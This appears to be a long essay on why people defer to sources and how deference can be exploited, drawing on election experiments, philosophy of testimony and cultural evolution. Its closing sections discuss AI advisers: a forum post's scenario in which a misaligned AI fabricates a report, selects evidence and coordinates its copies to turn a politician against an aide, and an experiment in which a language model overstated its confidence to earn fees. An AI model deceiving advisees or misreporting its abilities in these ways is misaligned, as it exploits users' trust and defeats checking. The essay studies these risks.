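The best test comes from American elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on real campaigns' leaflets, phone calls, home visits and advertisements. Nearly all compared voters a campaign had tried to persuade with similar voters it had left alone. The table gives the average effect on support for the campaign's side, with the range in which the true average probably lies.

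| Type of election and timing | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

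An effect of 0.13 points means a campaign persuades about one voter for every 800 it contacts. At the top of the range, it would persuade about one in 175. Kalla and Broockman treat their best estimate as zero for practical purposes, though a campaign that contacted 800,000 people and persuaded one in 800 would gain 1,000 votes, enough to decide a very close race.

They then ran nine studies of their own with Working America, an organisation whose canvassers went door to door, asked voters which issue mattered most to them and explained where the candidates stood on it. In a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia, these conversations raised support for the candidate Working America backed by about 11 points. In Ohio in August 2016, they raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points, but the gain had vanished by election day. Across all the randomised experiments measured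 in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was almost exactly zero.

Campaigns did better when they worked out whom to talk to. Working America used its early experiments to find which kinds of voters had responded, then concentrated on them. In one state, according to a summary of Kalla and Broockman's findings, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition. This evidence is weaker than that for the main result because it does not come from randomised experiments.

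These results show that voters are hard to persuade, but not that they check claims. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters in a general election have a party label to go by and have already heard most of what a campaign could tell them. Canvassing and leaflets seem to work better in primaries and on ballot measures, where there is no party label. Someone who votes by party label is using a cue, and may be deferring to the party as much as a convert defers to a preacher.

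The evidence on propaganda and advertising is less precise. Harkness (2020), in an article for UnHerd, reports Mercier's conclusion that Nazi propaganda and Hitler's speeches failed to win over most Germans. *The evolution of trust*, a review of Mercier's book in strategy+business, interprets him as saying that all advertising spending is wasted. Mercier makes an exception for messages that come from a credible source and rest on facts and reason, which covers a fair amount of advertising.

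Propaganda can also work without convincing anyone of anything new, by keeping people from hearing the other side. Checking what they are told does not protect them against this. Mercier thinks the Russian government has had little success in changing Russians' minds about the invasion of Ukraine, but much more in keeping out foreign news that might have changed them. The Chinese government floods social networks with celebrity gossip when it fears public anger.

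Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* objects that the failure of modern propaganda has little bearing on how humans evolved to persuade and deceive, because early humans did not live among competing strangers with mass media. The reviewer accepts that these failures offer some support for the claim that people are hard to sway. But the failures are weaker evidence about persuasion by a friend, a doctor or a village elder, who, unlike the writer of a leaflet, has people's trust and the time to persuade them.

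### Why people seem gullible

*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) defines gullible people as those who accept harmful messages because they defer too much. By this definition, a false belief is evidence of gullibility only if it does harm and someone talked the believer into it. Mercier argues that many notorious beliefs do not meet both conditions.

Some false beliefs spread without persuasion because they already feel right. About a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, and most of them had never heard of Galen, the physician of ancient Rome. Yet deference to Galen is the usual explanation for why European doctors bled their patients for many centuries. Mercier concludes that people everywhere find it natural to let something bad out of a sick body, and that the learned theories came later to justify the practice. Resistance to vaccines has similarly appeared in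 every society that introduced them, though the reasons people give have ranged from fear of autism to fear of turning into a cow.

People hold other beliefs sincerely but hardly act on them. Mercier calls these beliefs "reflective", and contrasts them with "intuitive" beliefs, which guide behaviour automatically, such as a person's belief that there is a desk in front of them. People in Pakistan have good reason to think that the intelligence services commit crimes, and they are afraid to say so in public. But Americans who say that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 hold conferences about it, and don't seem to expect the CIA to kill them. True beliefs can be reflective too. For example, knowing that the earth is moving quickly through space doesn't make people feel motion sick.

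People also profess absurd things for social reasons. When a North Korean official announces that the country's leader can teleport, Mercier thinks the official is competing with others to show loyalty, since only a very loyal person would say something so ridiculous. A recruit to an extreme movement may say things that appal outsiders precisely because doing so leaves the recruit with nowhere else to go.

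Critics could reasonably suspect that this defence makes the theory hard to refute. If people act on a false belief, defenders of the theory can say that it felt right to them anyway, and if people don't act on it, that it doesn't really count. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin put a version of this objection to Mercier, who conceded that people check less carefully when a mistake would do them little harm. Such mistakes can still do great harm to others. Mercier agrees that unfounded fear of nuclear power helped to close plants in countries such as Germany, and that thousands of people died from the pollution of the coal plants that ran instead.

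Wiblin also looked for beliefs that hurt the people who hold them, and suggested multilevel marketing. Recruits to these schemes buy stock to sell to their friends and earn a share from anyone they recruit, which can pay off only for the first few per cent who join. Mercier guessed that many members enjoy the selling and lose little, but admitted not knowing the figures. Mercier also has no good explanation for homeopathy's popularity in France. The marketing schemes are more awkward for Mercier's view, because friends recruit friends, and a speaker's concern for the listener's interests is supposed to be one of the best signs of reliability.

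### Strangers and second-hand claims

The mechanisms evolved for conversations among people who knew one another and could often check what they heard. People now hear from strangers about vaccines, distant wars and the origin of species. Mercier accepts that this change can mislead people, and compares it with the effect of cheap, tasty food on appetites that evolved when food was scarce.

People consistently make the error of counting a single source many times. Ten friends who recommend a diet may all have read the same article, yet their advice sounds like ten pieces of evidence. Religious and traditional beliefs may gain strength this way, because a child hears them from parents, uncles and neighbours who all learned them from the previous generation. Mercier adds that members of laboratory groups rarely follow one another as far as economists' models predict, because a few stubborn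 members ignore everyone else.

Sperber and colleagues also point out that confidence in a claim should fall with every person it passes through. If each person in a chain repeats it correctly 95% of the time, the tenth version has only about a 60% chance of matching the original. People would notice contradictions and borrowed opinions if all the speakers were in one room, but they seldom do when a claim has spread through a population. The paper calls vigilance on this scale "short-sighted" and accepts that it does not stop "mistaken ideas, undeserved reputations and empty creeds" from spreading.

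Reputations are especially vulnerable, since people often accept that someone is a great thinker only because everyone else does. A follower who then hears the great thinker say something absurd should doubt either the statement or the thinker. Sperber and colleagues think that many followers instead decide that the statement must have a deeper meaning, and leave the authorities to interpret it. These followers can't check the statement against their existing beliefs, because they don't know what it means.

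Societies make up for some of this with institutions. Medical schools certify doctors, lawyers cross-examine witnesses in court, and scientific journals ask other scientists to review papers. Mercier puts great weight on reputation. A newspaper photograph is credible because the newspaper's reputation would suffer if the photograph turned out to be fake, and this was already true when faking photographs was easy. If trusted institutions disappeared, Mercier would expect people to stop changing their minds rather than start believing everything.

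Mercier applied the same reasoning to AI in the 80,000 Hours interview, while admitting to knowing little about large language models. The interview took place before the chatbot experiments of 2025 and 2026. Mercier thought extra articles would make no difference, because people already ignore most of what they could read, but that tailoring arguments to each person could help. In Mercier's view, a philosopher like Peter Singer would persuade far more readers by talking to each of them and answering their objections, but nobody could hold that many conversations, and few people would make time for them. Chatbots can hold that many conversations, and more than a billion people now choose to talk to them.

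## The view that deference is reasonable and can still be exploited

Most people can't check most of what they hear, however vigilant they are. Psychologists study how people come to believe claims they can't check, and philosophers ask whether people are right to believe them. Many philosophers think they usually are, and some add that trusting others in this way leaves people open to exploitation even when they haven't been careless.

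### Whether trust needs evidence

A traveller in a foreign city asks a stranger the way to her hotel, and he says it is three blocks down the road. She knows nothing about him and very little about how honest the locals are. Nearly everyone would believe him, but philosophers disagree about what would justify believing him.

Reductionists hold that she needs positive reasons to think the stranger reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on what other people have told her. In the version that philosophers trace to Hume, she hears the stranger's words, remembers that what people told her in the past mostly turned out to be true, and infers that the hotel is probably where he says. Testimony thus "reduces" to perception, memory and inference.

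The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several objections to the view that hearers need evidence that testimony in general is reliable. A hearer who checked Alice's word by asking Bill would then need someone to vouch for Bill. Nobody has personally confirmed enough history, medicine and biology to know that testimony on such subjects is reliable. It also makes little sense to rate all testimony together, since friends are very reliable about which music they like and often much less reliable about politics. Elizabeth Fricker, who pressed this last point, defends a narrower reductionism, on which the hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker on this subject and occasion. For example, someone whose friend says he has a new puppy may have such reasons because the last time he said so, she visited and saw the puppy.

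Fricker's version makes it harder to justify the beliefs of the traveller, who has no history with the stranger, and of three-year-olds, who have not lived long enough to check their parents' record. Fricker exempted young children from the requirement in 1995. Other reductionists reply that the traveller can use the context. For example, a passer-by may have little to gain from sending her the wrong way. Evidence that people are poor at spotting lies raises another objection. If justified belief requires hearers to be good at it, people are justified in believing far less than they suppose.

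Non-reductionists think the traveller may believe what people tell her without positive reasons, as long as she has no reason to doubt it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared testimony with eyesight, which people also trust without first proving it reliable. He thought that humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker should not be trusted. Modern defenders include C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters typically argue for the view a priori, from general principles rather than speakers' records.

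Critics say the non-reductionist rule permits gullibility. In an example of Jennifer Lackey's, someone sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no evidence about whether aliens tell the truth or whether their words mean what they would in English. Believing the notebook seems foolish, yet the rule appears to allow it.

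The two sides agree about most ordinary cases, because an adult listening to a familiar doctor usually has some reason to trust and none to doubt. They differ about people with no evidence either way. Neither rule protects people much against a competent fraud, who gives his victims reasons to trust him and hides the reasons for doubt. The arthritis patients who believed the man in the white coat satisfied both rules, because they had seen many people in white coats give sound advice and had noticed nothing wrong with this one.

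### Letting an authority's word replace one's own reasons

In a 1985 paper, John Hardwig argued that people, including experts, are "epistemically dependent" on one another. Nguyen gives the example of his wife, a chemist who specialises in analysing organic compounds by mass spectrometry. She has little expertise in most other branches of chemistry, or in the statistical software built into the instruments she uses every day. The case for climate change combines physics, chemistry, meteorology, geology, statistics and computer modelling, and no one can follow all of it. A scientist who refused to take anything on trust would therefore know less than one who trusted colleagues.

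Linda Zagzebski makes a stronger claim about such trust. She holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that *replaces* their other reasons on the matter instead of adding to them. Suppose a woman thinks she has a cold because she felt the same when she had one last winter, but a doctor examines her and says it is pneumonia. On Zagzebski's view, the woman should no longer treat how she felt last winter as evidence for or against the diagnosis.

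Suppose a doctor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A patient who always defers will also get 90 right. If she instead overrules the doctor on 20 questions, without knowing when the doctor is likely to be wrong, she will turn about 18 right answers into wrong ones and correct only two, lowering her score to about 74. But a patient who overrules the doctor on just four questions, because she knows about an allergy the doctor has forgotten, might be right on three of them and score 92. Overruling an authority improves accuracy when the authority is wrong in more than half of the cases chosen, and people sometimes know which cases those are.

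Lackey objects with the case of an otherwise reliable pastor who tells the congregation that women are inherently inferior to men. If the pastor's word replaces all their other reasons, everything they know about women stops counting, and they are justified in believing the pastor's claim. A defender of Zagzebski could answer that the remark shows the pastor is no authority on this subject. But the congregation could see that only by using the reasons they were supposed to have set aside. Lackey and others prefer to treat an authority's word as a very strong reason that people weigh with their other reasons. People who do this lose a little accuracy when the authority is good, but they have some defence when the authority is bad.

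### Copying successful people

There is also an evolutionary argument for deference. *Bad Beliefs* (Levy, 2022), by the philosopher Neil Levy, retells the story of Burke and Wills, whose expedition set out to cross Australia in the nineteenth century. Running short of food, the explorers accepted cakes that the local Yandruwandha people had made from a plant called nardoo. They then turned down further help and made their own cakes by grinding the seeds, adding water and baking the result. They didn't know to roast the seeds before grinding them, as the Yandruwandha did, which removes toxins. Only one man survived, after accepting more help.

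Europeans made a similar mistake with corn. They brought it home from the Americas without the custom of cooking it with wood ash, lime or ground seashells, and many people who lived on it developed pellagra, a disease that can end in dementia and death. The ash releases niacin, a vitamin the body can't otherwise get from corn. The people who used it didn't know about niacin, and often told ethnographers only that it was their custom. A clever cook who left out the ash because it seemed pointless would have felt no ill effects for some time, and would then have had trouble connecting the illness with the recipe.

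Cleverness and motivation are not enough to recover such knowledge once it is lost. In the 1820s an epidemic seems to have killed many of the older Polar Inuit, and the group lost the skills of building kayaks and a particular kind of snow house. The survivors badly needed both and had many related skills, but they failed to reinvent them. Their numbers fell for decades, until they relearned the techniques from another group in about 1862.

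If useful practices are this hard to work out, a learner does better to copy someone, and has to choose whom. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) proposes that natural selection favoured people who could pick out the most successful individuals and copy them. On this theory, selection also favoured people who flattered those individuals, because flatterers could spend more time with them and so had a better chance to learn. Prestige is then the deference that people give freely in exchange for access to knowledge.

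Learners often can't tell whether a great hunter succeeds because of the choice of arrows, the diet or the prayers, so they copy more or less everything. In a 1993 experiment that Levy describes, an adult pulled sweets within reach using a rake with its teeth pointing down, which let many sweets slip through. Chimpanzees given the rake turned it over and got more sweets, while children tended to copy the adult. A 2012 study found that adults also copy unnecessary steps, unless they hear that the demonstrator is a novice.

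People who copy everything a prestigious person does can be exploited by anyone who borrows that person's prestige, which is why watchmakers pay athletes to wear their watches. Prestige is also an imperfect guide to skill. In a large online experiment presented at the Cultural Evolution Society conference (2024), people's readiness to follow prestigious individuals produced very unequal groups, led by a few highly influential members who were typically but not always skilled.

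The argument also relies on favorable examples. Many societies passed on harmful customs, such as bloodletting, just as faithfully. Copying tradition is a good policy when groups with the wrong practice suffered and groups with the right one prospered, as with poisonous food. Groups don't suffer or prosper according to whether their belief about the age of the earth is right, so the survival of such a belief over many generations is poor evidence that it is true.

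Researchers in this tradition disagree with Sperber and Mercier about how selectively people learn from others. Levy thinks the two sides are mostly describing different things. People can retell a folk tale from its gist, because the exact words rarely matter, but they have to copy every step when detoxifying a seed.

### Rational belief in a polluted environment

Levy uses these ideas to explain why people reject vaccines, evolution and climate science. Levy calls a belief "bad" if it conflicts with what the relevant experts think, even though the evidence or the experts' opinion is widely available. The philosopher Quassim Cassam attributes many such beliefs to faults of character. Cassam's example is Oliver, who believes that government agents demolished the World Trade Center. Cassam calls Oliver gullible, cynical and prejudiced. Levy had begun a book that blamed bad beliefs on failures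 of rationality, but came to think that people who hold them mostly reason as well as everyone else.

Levy compares people who trust unreliable sources to a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have altered the tourist office's map. The tourist read the map correctly and had no reason to suspect it. Similarly, people on both sides of the climate debate believe sources that seem to them competent and well-meaning, and most could not explain how carbon dioxide warms the air. They have "higher-order evidence", which concerns how reliable the sources are and what other people make of the facts. Levy holds that this is real evidence and that people on both sides respond to it sensibly, but that some have come to trust unreliable sources.

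Several philosophers have suggested signs that laypeople could use to recognise a real expert. Levy argues that people have "polluted" all of these signs by faking them or by giving others grounds to doubt them.

| Sign of expertise | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Credentials and publications | Drug companies and the publisher Elsevier produced promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. |
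| Correct predictions | Laypeople often can't tell what a scientific theory predicts, or whether it happened. |
| Skill in argument | Some creationists win debates by raising more points than an opponent has time to answer. |
| Agreement among experts | Experts would also agree if universities refused doctorates to dissenters. |
| Honesty | Each side accuses the other of lying, and both can point to real scandals. |

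For example, a small group of conservative doctors set up the American College of Pediatricians. When it condemned gender reassignment surgery, many people mistook this for the view of the whole profession. The profession's main body, the American Academy of Pediatrics, has a much more positive view of the surgery.

Even honest research can mislead people if someone else chooses which results they see. Suppose a company pays for 50 small, properly run studies of a harmful product, and each has a one in ten chance of finding no harm. About five will find none, and the company can publicise only those five. Levy cites modelling by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall in which this kind of selection made policymakers increasingly confident of a falsehood, even though they also heard from scientists who were converging on the truth.

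Levy makes a good case that people with bad beliefs need not be stupid or lazy, but a weaker case that they are fully rational. By Levy's own definition, most of them could easily find out that the experts disagree with them, so they need some reason to discount the experts. Levy argues that people sensibly give more weight to those who share their values. But shared values are only some evidence that a speaker means well, and very little evidence that the speaker understands a subject. For example, an honest politician who agrees with a voter about taxes can still be wrong about how carbon dioxide affects the climate.

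Levy proposes cleaning up the environment, for instance by making it harder for people without expertise to look like experts. Critics may call this manipulation, since it changes beliefs without presenting any arguments. Levy replies that a reliable sign of expertise is itself a reason to believe, so making the signs more reliable gives people better reasons. This reply is convincing if the people who decide who counts as an expert are themselves reliable, but a government that wanted to silence its critics could describe its actions in the same way.

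### Trust that stops asking questions

Nguyen agrees with Levy that critics like Cassam blame the believer too quickly. He calls his approach "hostile epistemology", the study of how features of the environment exploit people's mental weaknesses, especially those that nobody with limited time could avoid. Oliver may have trusted an impostor institution that looked official and told him to ignore all the others. Cassam, too, relies on institutions to tell him which sources are discredited. Nguyen does not claim to know that Oliver was misled in this way, only that it would explain his beliefs as well as Cassam's account does.

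Nguyen thinks much of the danger comes from the nature of trust. *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes one kind of trust as relying on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. People can trust objects in this way, although most philosophers follow Annette Baier in reserving trust, and the sense of betrayal when it is broken, for dealings with other people. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests every step, and is merely disappointed when it gives way. On a pavement she thinks about other things, and if the pavement collapses she feels something closer to betrayal. Climbers talk this way about their ropes, as earthquake survivors do about the ground. Nguyen's explanation is that people treat what they trust in this way as part of themselves, like their own memory or hands.

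Nguyen considers the objection that people who feel betrayed by a phone are really angry with its maker, and answers that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wonders what has happened to that rope, not what its manufacturer intended. Some machine-learning systems also work in ways that even their makers don't understand.

The attitude saves a lot of effort. Nguyen goes to whatever meeting the online calendar shows and buys whatever is on the family's shared shopping list, without questioning either. But it also lets the trusted source shape a person's beliefs almost directly. People can start checking again if something goes obviously wrong, such as when the calendar sends them to an empty room. If a source is wrong about distant or technical matters, though, its users may never see such an obvious sign of the error.

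### The feeling of having understood

People also need to know when to stop thinking about a question, since they could research almost anything forever. In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen suggests that they often go by feeling, continuing while they are confused and stopping when they feel the pleasant "a-ha" of things making sense. This works fairly well as long as that feeling usually comes with real understanding.

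People can feel that they understand something when they don't, and someone who wants to mislead them can aim to produce only the feeling. When people understand something, they can sort new cases easily, see connections, produce explanations and pass them on to others. A conspiracy theory offers all of this, because it explains every event, sorts everyone into friends and enemies, and is easy to pass on. An honest historian, by contrast, has to include the facts that don't fit. Nguyen got the idea from his mother, who used to say that fast food would always taste better than her cooking because the people who made it didn't have to care whether it was good for him.

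A theory can produce the same feeling without anyone meaning to deceive. Nguyen's other example is a single score, such as a university's figure for "student success", calculated from graduation rates and later employment. Administrators adopt such figures for good reasons, but a clear number can lead people to stop asking whether it measures the right thing.

Nguyen offers this as a plausible hypothesis that would tie together findings from psychology, sociology and history, but he has not tested it directly. It suggests being most suspicious of ideas that are unusually satisfying, though deceivers can adapt to that precaution too. When viewers grew wary of slick, well-produced talks, Nguyen says, videos appeared of someone speaking plainly into a webcam in a basement. He expects this contest to continue indefinitely, with deceivers trying to exploit each new rule of thumb.

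### Doing one's own research

The obvious alternative is to judge the arguments oneself. Cassam thinks that people should confront dubious claims, and that those who refuse lose the right to be confident. Saul Kripke took the opposite view. When he read part of an article defending astrology, he could not refute its specific claims, but he assumed it was worthless and moved on.

Levy tried to follow Cassam's advice with a book by Rex Fleming, an atmospheric scientist with a doctorate and papers in respectable journals, who denies that carbon dioxide warms the planet. Levy had followed climate science for more than ten years but could not understand Fleming's summary of the argument, let alone find the mistake. The relevant Wikipedia article was too mathematical for him. He estimated that a proper rebuttal would take hundreds of hours, starting with school mathematics. There are also many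 other sceptics to answer.

History also requires specialist knowledge, even though historians write in ordinary language. In 2019 the writer Naomi Wolf learned during a radio interview that she had misread the legal term "death recorded" in nineteenth-century court records. She thought it meant that a man had been executed, when it meant that he was spared. Her book grew out of an Oxford doctorate that specialists had examined, and a leading human rights lawyer had read the term the same way. She needed an expert on how courts of that period recorded sentences.

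Cassam accepts that ordinary people can't be expected to learn structural engineering to answer conspiracy theories about the World Trade Center, and says they should work out which experts to believe. To do that, they have to rely on the polluted signs of expertise. Levy suspects that people who say they found the better expert's arguments more convincing were often swayed by knowing which side the consensus was on.

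*Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes what happens to a reader who does follow the arguments. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found the case obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals just as obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky but whose theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

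The reasoning follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

odds after hearing the argument = odds before × (chance that a true theory sounds convincing ÷ chance that a false one does)

Suppose ten out of 1,000 unorthodox theories are true, and a layperson finds 90% of both the true and the false ones convincing. The layperson is then convinced by nine true theories and 891 false ones, so a theory they find convincing still has only a 1% chance of being true. An expert who is convinced by 90% of the true theories but only 10% of the false ones finds nine true theories and 99 false ones convincing, so a theory that convinces the expert has about an 8% chance of being true. A convincing argument therefore gives the expert some evidence that a theory is true, but gives the layperson none.

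A layperson who always accepts a convincing argument will end up believing whoever argues best. Alexander thinks most people sense this and protect themselves by refusing to be argued into anything that sounds weird. Good doctors do something similar when they ignore an exciting new study until others have repeated it and reviewed the combined results. The usual danger comes from salesmen and politicians, but chatbots have also changed people's minds with arguments in experiments.

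The policy has costs, some of which Alexander points out. What sounds weird depends on where a person grew up, and in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. Refusing to listen protects false beliefs as well as true ones, and would leave Oliver's beliefs unchanged. The arithmetic also doesn't support Alexander's statement that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the argument was right, because it leaves him with the 1% he started with.

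If everyone deferred to the experts, nobody would correct them. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, and some were so sure that they supported fines for anyone who promoted the correct theory, that bacteria were responsible. Levy still thinks that scientists must ignore most objections to get any work done, and that a consensus deserves deference once every relevant discipline has tested it over many years. Levy thought climate science had reached that point but the science of COVID-19 in 2020 had not. Even in that case, Levy thought almost anyone who dissented was more likely to be wrong than the epidemiologists advising governments, although science as a whole might learn something from the dissent.

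## The view that an AI adviser could earn trust and then misuse it

The man in the white coat gave bad advice to everyone he treated, so his patients could in principle have caught him by comparing notes. An adviser who is right for years and misleads a client once is much harder to catch. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how people decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. An adviser becomes credible by giving accurate and valuable information, whatever the motive for giving it, and in some situations it is then in the adviser's interest to "cash in" on that reputation. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), advisers in such models usually build trust early and then exploit it, which destroys the trust.

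Suppose a financial adviser expects to earn £1,000 a year from a client for another ten years, and could make £5,000 by selling her one bad investment. If she is certain to find out and leave, he would give up £10,000 to gain £5,000, so he has reason to stay honest until he has fewer than five years left. If she has only a one in ten chance of finding out, his expected loss is £1,000 and he gains by cheating from the start. Fear of losing a reputation therefore does little to restrain an adviser on matters the client can't check.

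### One false claim among many true ones

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from early 2026, makes a similar argument about AI. "Misaligned" means that an AI has aims its developers did not intend. The writer worries about an AI that people do well to believe, because it is nearly always right, but that occasionally tells them something false for reasons of its own. The writer thinks people wrongly imagine AI persuasion as a sales pitch, which is less worrying because customers know what a salesman wants and can walk away.

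In the main example, such an AI tries to convince a busy politician that a loyal aide of many years is secretly working against them. It raises the concern in its usual helpful tone. Over the next month, the chief of staff remarks that the aide has hardly been at work. The AI fabricates a think tank report to show that the aide's foreign policy advice has been consistently bad. Angry emails arrive, only some of them from real constituents, about an issue the aide had said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence in the aide's favor, the AI picks out the weakest. The politician also remembers dismissing the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

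The politician has no particular reason to doubt this claim, because the AI has often told them surprising things that turned out to be true. The post's writer thinks an AI could convince most people of something slightly outlandish, such as the aide's treachery, and that this would be enough to do harm. The writer does not think an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3.

The argument depends on two large assumptions. The first is that AIs do every remote job better than people and speed up AI research a hundredfold, a stage the writer takes from role-playing exercises by the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The second is that these AIs are trying to make people believe particular falsehoods, either because someone tampered with their training or because they seek power. The argument is about what such AIs could achieve, and gives little reason to think that AIs will have these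 aims.

### What an AI could do with the things that shape belief

The post lists the main influences on what people believe and considers how an AI could use each. The first is the source's track record. The writer considers this a primary advantage for the AI, since it would be among the most competent advisers a politician had. This advantage depends on people noticing how often an AI is right and trusting it accordingly, and researchers have tested in experiments whether they do.

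People also go by what others around them believe. The AI that advises the politician may also advise the chief of staff and the voters, although its copies would have to coordinate, perhaps through shared documents. In the example, all six sources that support the claim about the aide trace back to the same AI. People already tend to count one source several times, and they would find the repetition harder to spot if each version were worded differently.

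An AI that was usually right would become an authority, and colleagues would be surprised when anyone disagreed with it. People would also talk to it every day, giving it many chances to repeat a claim. Repeated statements can feel true because they are familiar, as the Brussels experiments on crime reports suggest.

An AI can present a request as good for a politician, for example by saying that it will help with re-election, though the writer is not sure that this would always work. The politician also has a more general incentive to believe the AI about everything, because one who stops to check each piece of advice will work more slowly than a rival who simply follows it, and will usually find that the advice was right. Believing the AI can therefore be a sensible policy even though some of its claims are false.

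The list also includes comfort, evidence and the desire to find the truth. An AI that knows someone well can fit a claim to what that person already thinks. It can fake evidence, but the writer suspects it would seldom need to lie, since it could show only the facts on one side. A company misleads people in the same way when it publicises only the five favourable studies out of fifty. The writer thinks the desire to find the truth is the hardest influence to exploit, because people who are suspicious and willing to check can protect themselves. However, the writer expects most officials won't make the effort.

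Human leaders and advertisers also use nearly all of these influences. An AI would be unusual because it could use them all at once, on a politician and everyone the politician might consult.

### What a good record can't reveal

Bayes' rule shows how much a small suspicion about an adviser's motives should matter. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and an adviser affirms 98% of true claims and 2% of false ones. If the adviser affirms this claim, the chance that it is true becomes:

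(0.10 × 0.98) ÷ (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.098 ÷ 0.116 ≈ 84%

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the adviser has a hidden aim on this subject and would affirm the claim whether or not it was true. The adviser would then affirm a true claim 98.2% of the time (0.9 × 98% + 10%) and a false one 11.8% of the time (0.9 × 2% + 10%). The same calculation now gives the claim only a 48% chance of being true.

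| What the client assumes about the adviser | Affirms the claim if true | Affirms the claim if false | Chance it is true once affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% accurate, no hidden aim | 98% | 2% | 84% |
| 98% accurate, 1% chance of a hidden aim | 98% | 3% | 79% |
| 98% accurate, 10% chance of a hidden aim | 98.2% | 11.8% | 48% |
| Otherwise never wrong, 10% chance of a hidden aim | 100% | 10% | 53% |

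Suppose the client has checked 1,000 of the adviser's answers on other subjects and found 980 correct. An adviser that misleads her only on this subject would be as likely to produce that record as one with no hidden aim, so the record gives her no reason to change her estimate of 10%. The last row of the table shows that even a perfect record elsewhere would raise her confidence in the claim only to 53%.

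Checking would work much better against an adviser that was equally dishonest on every subject. If it affirmed a random tenth of all claims whether or not they were true, it would affirm about 12 of every 100 false claims instead of two, and she would soon notice. But an adviser with a hidden aim can be honest wherever she is likely to check. She would learn more by occasionally investigating a claim on a difficult subject, provided the adviser couldn't predict which one.

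The 10% figure is only an illustration, and the right figure for a real adviser could be far lower. At 1%, the adviser's word still raises the probability to 79%. So how far people should trust a very accurate AI on matters they can't check depends heavily on how likely it is to have a hidden aim, and its accuracy on other matters is poor evidence of whether it has one.

An error may not expose the adviser even when the client discovers it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse a game in which a user can do a task herself or pay an AI agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent knows whether it will probably succeed and reports high or low confidence. It earns the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. The user doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it is honest, and she sees its performance only if she delegates.

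Arghal and colleagues prove that an agent trying to maximise its fees will not always report honestly in the two-round version of this game. A user who believed its reports were honest would see a failure after a confident report as an honest mistake, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation for honesty. They then had a large language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. By their calculation, such reporting eliminated 68% of what users could have gained from delegating. Most of that loss would remain even if users understood how the agent behaved, because its reports would still lack the information they needed.

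In this experiment the model exaggerated its abilities in a game that rewarded exaggeration. This is very different from plotting against a politician's aide, but it shows that a model with accurate information about its chances may still misreport them when it has an incentive.

### Signs of reliability that cost a chatbot nothing

An AI might also gain trust that its record doesn't justify, without anyone intending it. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that chatbots may get past people's epistemic vigilance because they can easily show the signs of a reliable speaker. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, and Maynard describes it as "hypothesis-generating rather than hypothesis-confirming".

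A person who explains tax law fluently has usually studied it, so fluency is a fairly good sign of knowledge in people. A language model, however, writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Similarly, a friend who patiently answers a ninth question at midnight shows goodwill by giving up time and sleep, but a chatbot's patience involves no such sacrifice. A chatbot also earns no commission and seems to have no stake in whether anyone believes it. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals", meaning that the fluency and helpfulness are real but are not evidence of the knowledge and goodwill they usually indicate in a person.

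People have learned to discount other signals that are easy to produce, such as an advertiser's claim that a product is the best. Maynard gives three reasons why they might not discount a chatbot's signals. Its answers look as though they took effort to write, they have no obvious motive behind them, and they address the user's particular question, which in a person would show attention.

Maynard suggests two more ways vigilance could fail. First, users may rely on a chatbot to judge whether an argument is good or a source trustworthy, as well as to find information. Second, training chatbots on human ratings can teach them to agree with users. In 2024 research that Maynard cites, raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that flattered their views over a correct one.

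Some parts of the hypothesis have stronger evidence than others. Several experiments have found that people are more inclined to believe statements that are easy to process, even when they know better or have been warned. A study of 666 people found that those who used AI more were less inclined to think critically, but people who think less critically may simply be more likely to use AI. Maynard expects the effect to be weaker when users know the subject, compare several sources, face an important decision or have seen the chatbot make obvious mistakes. People learned to distrust advertising over the twentieth century and might learn to judge chatbots too, if anything in a chatbot's answers helps predict when they are wrong.

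Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable, because they use AI more, trust themselves to notice errors and are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. The link with effortful thinking in the Italian chatbot study fits this idea, but it fits the central route to persuasion equally well.

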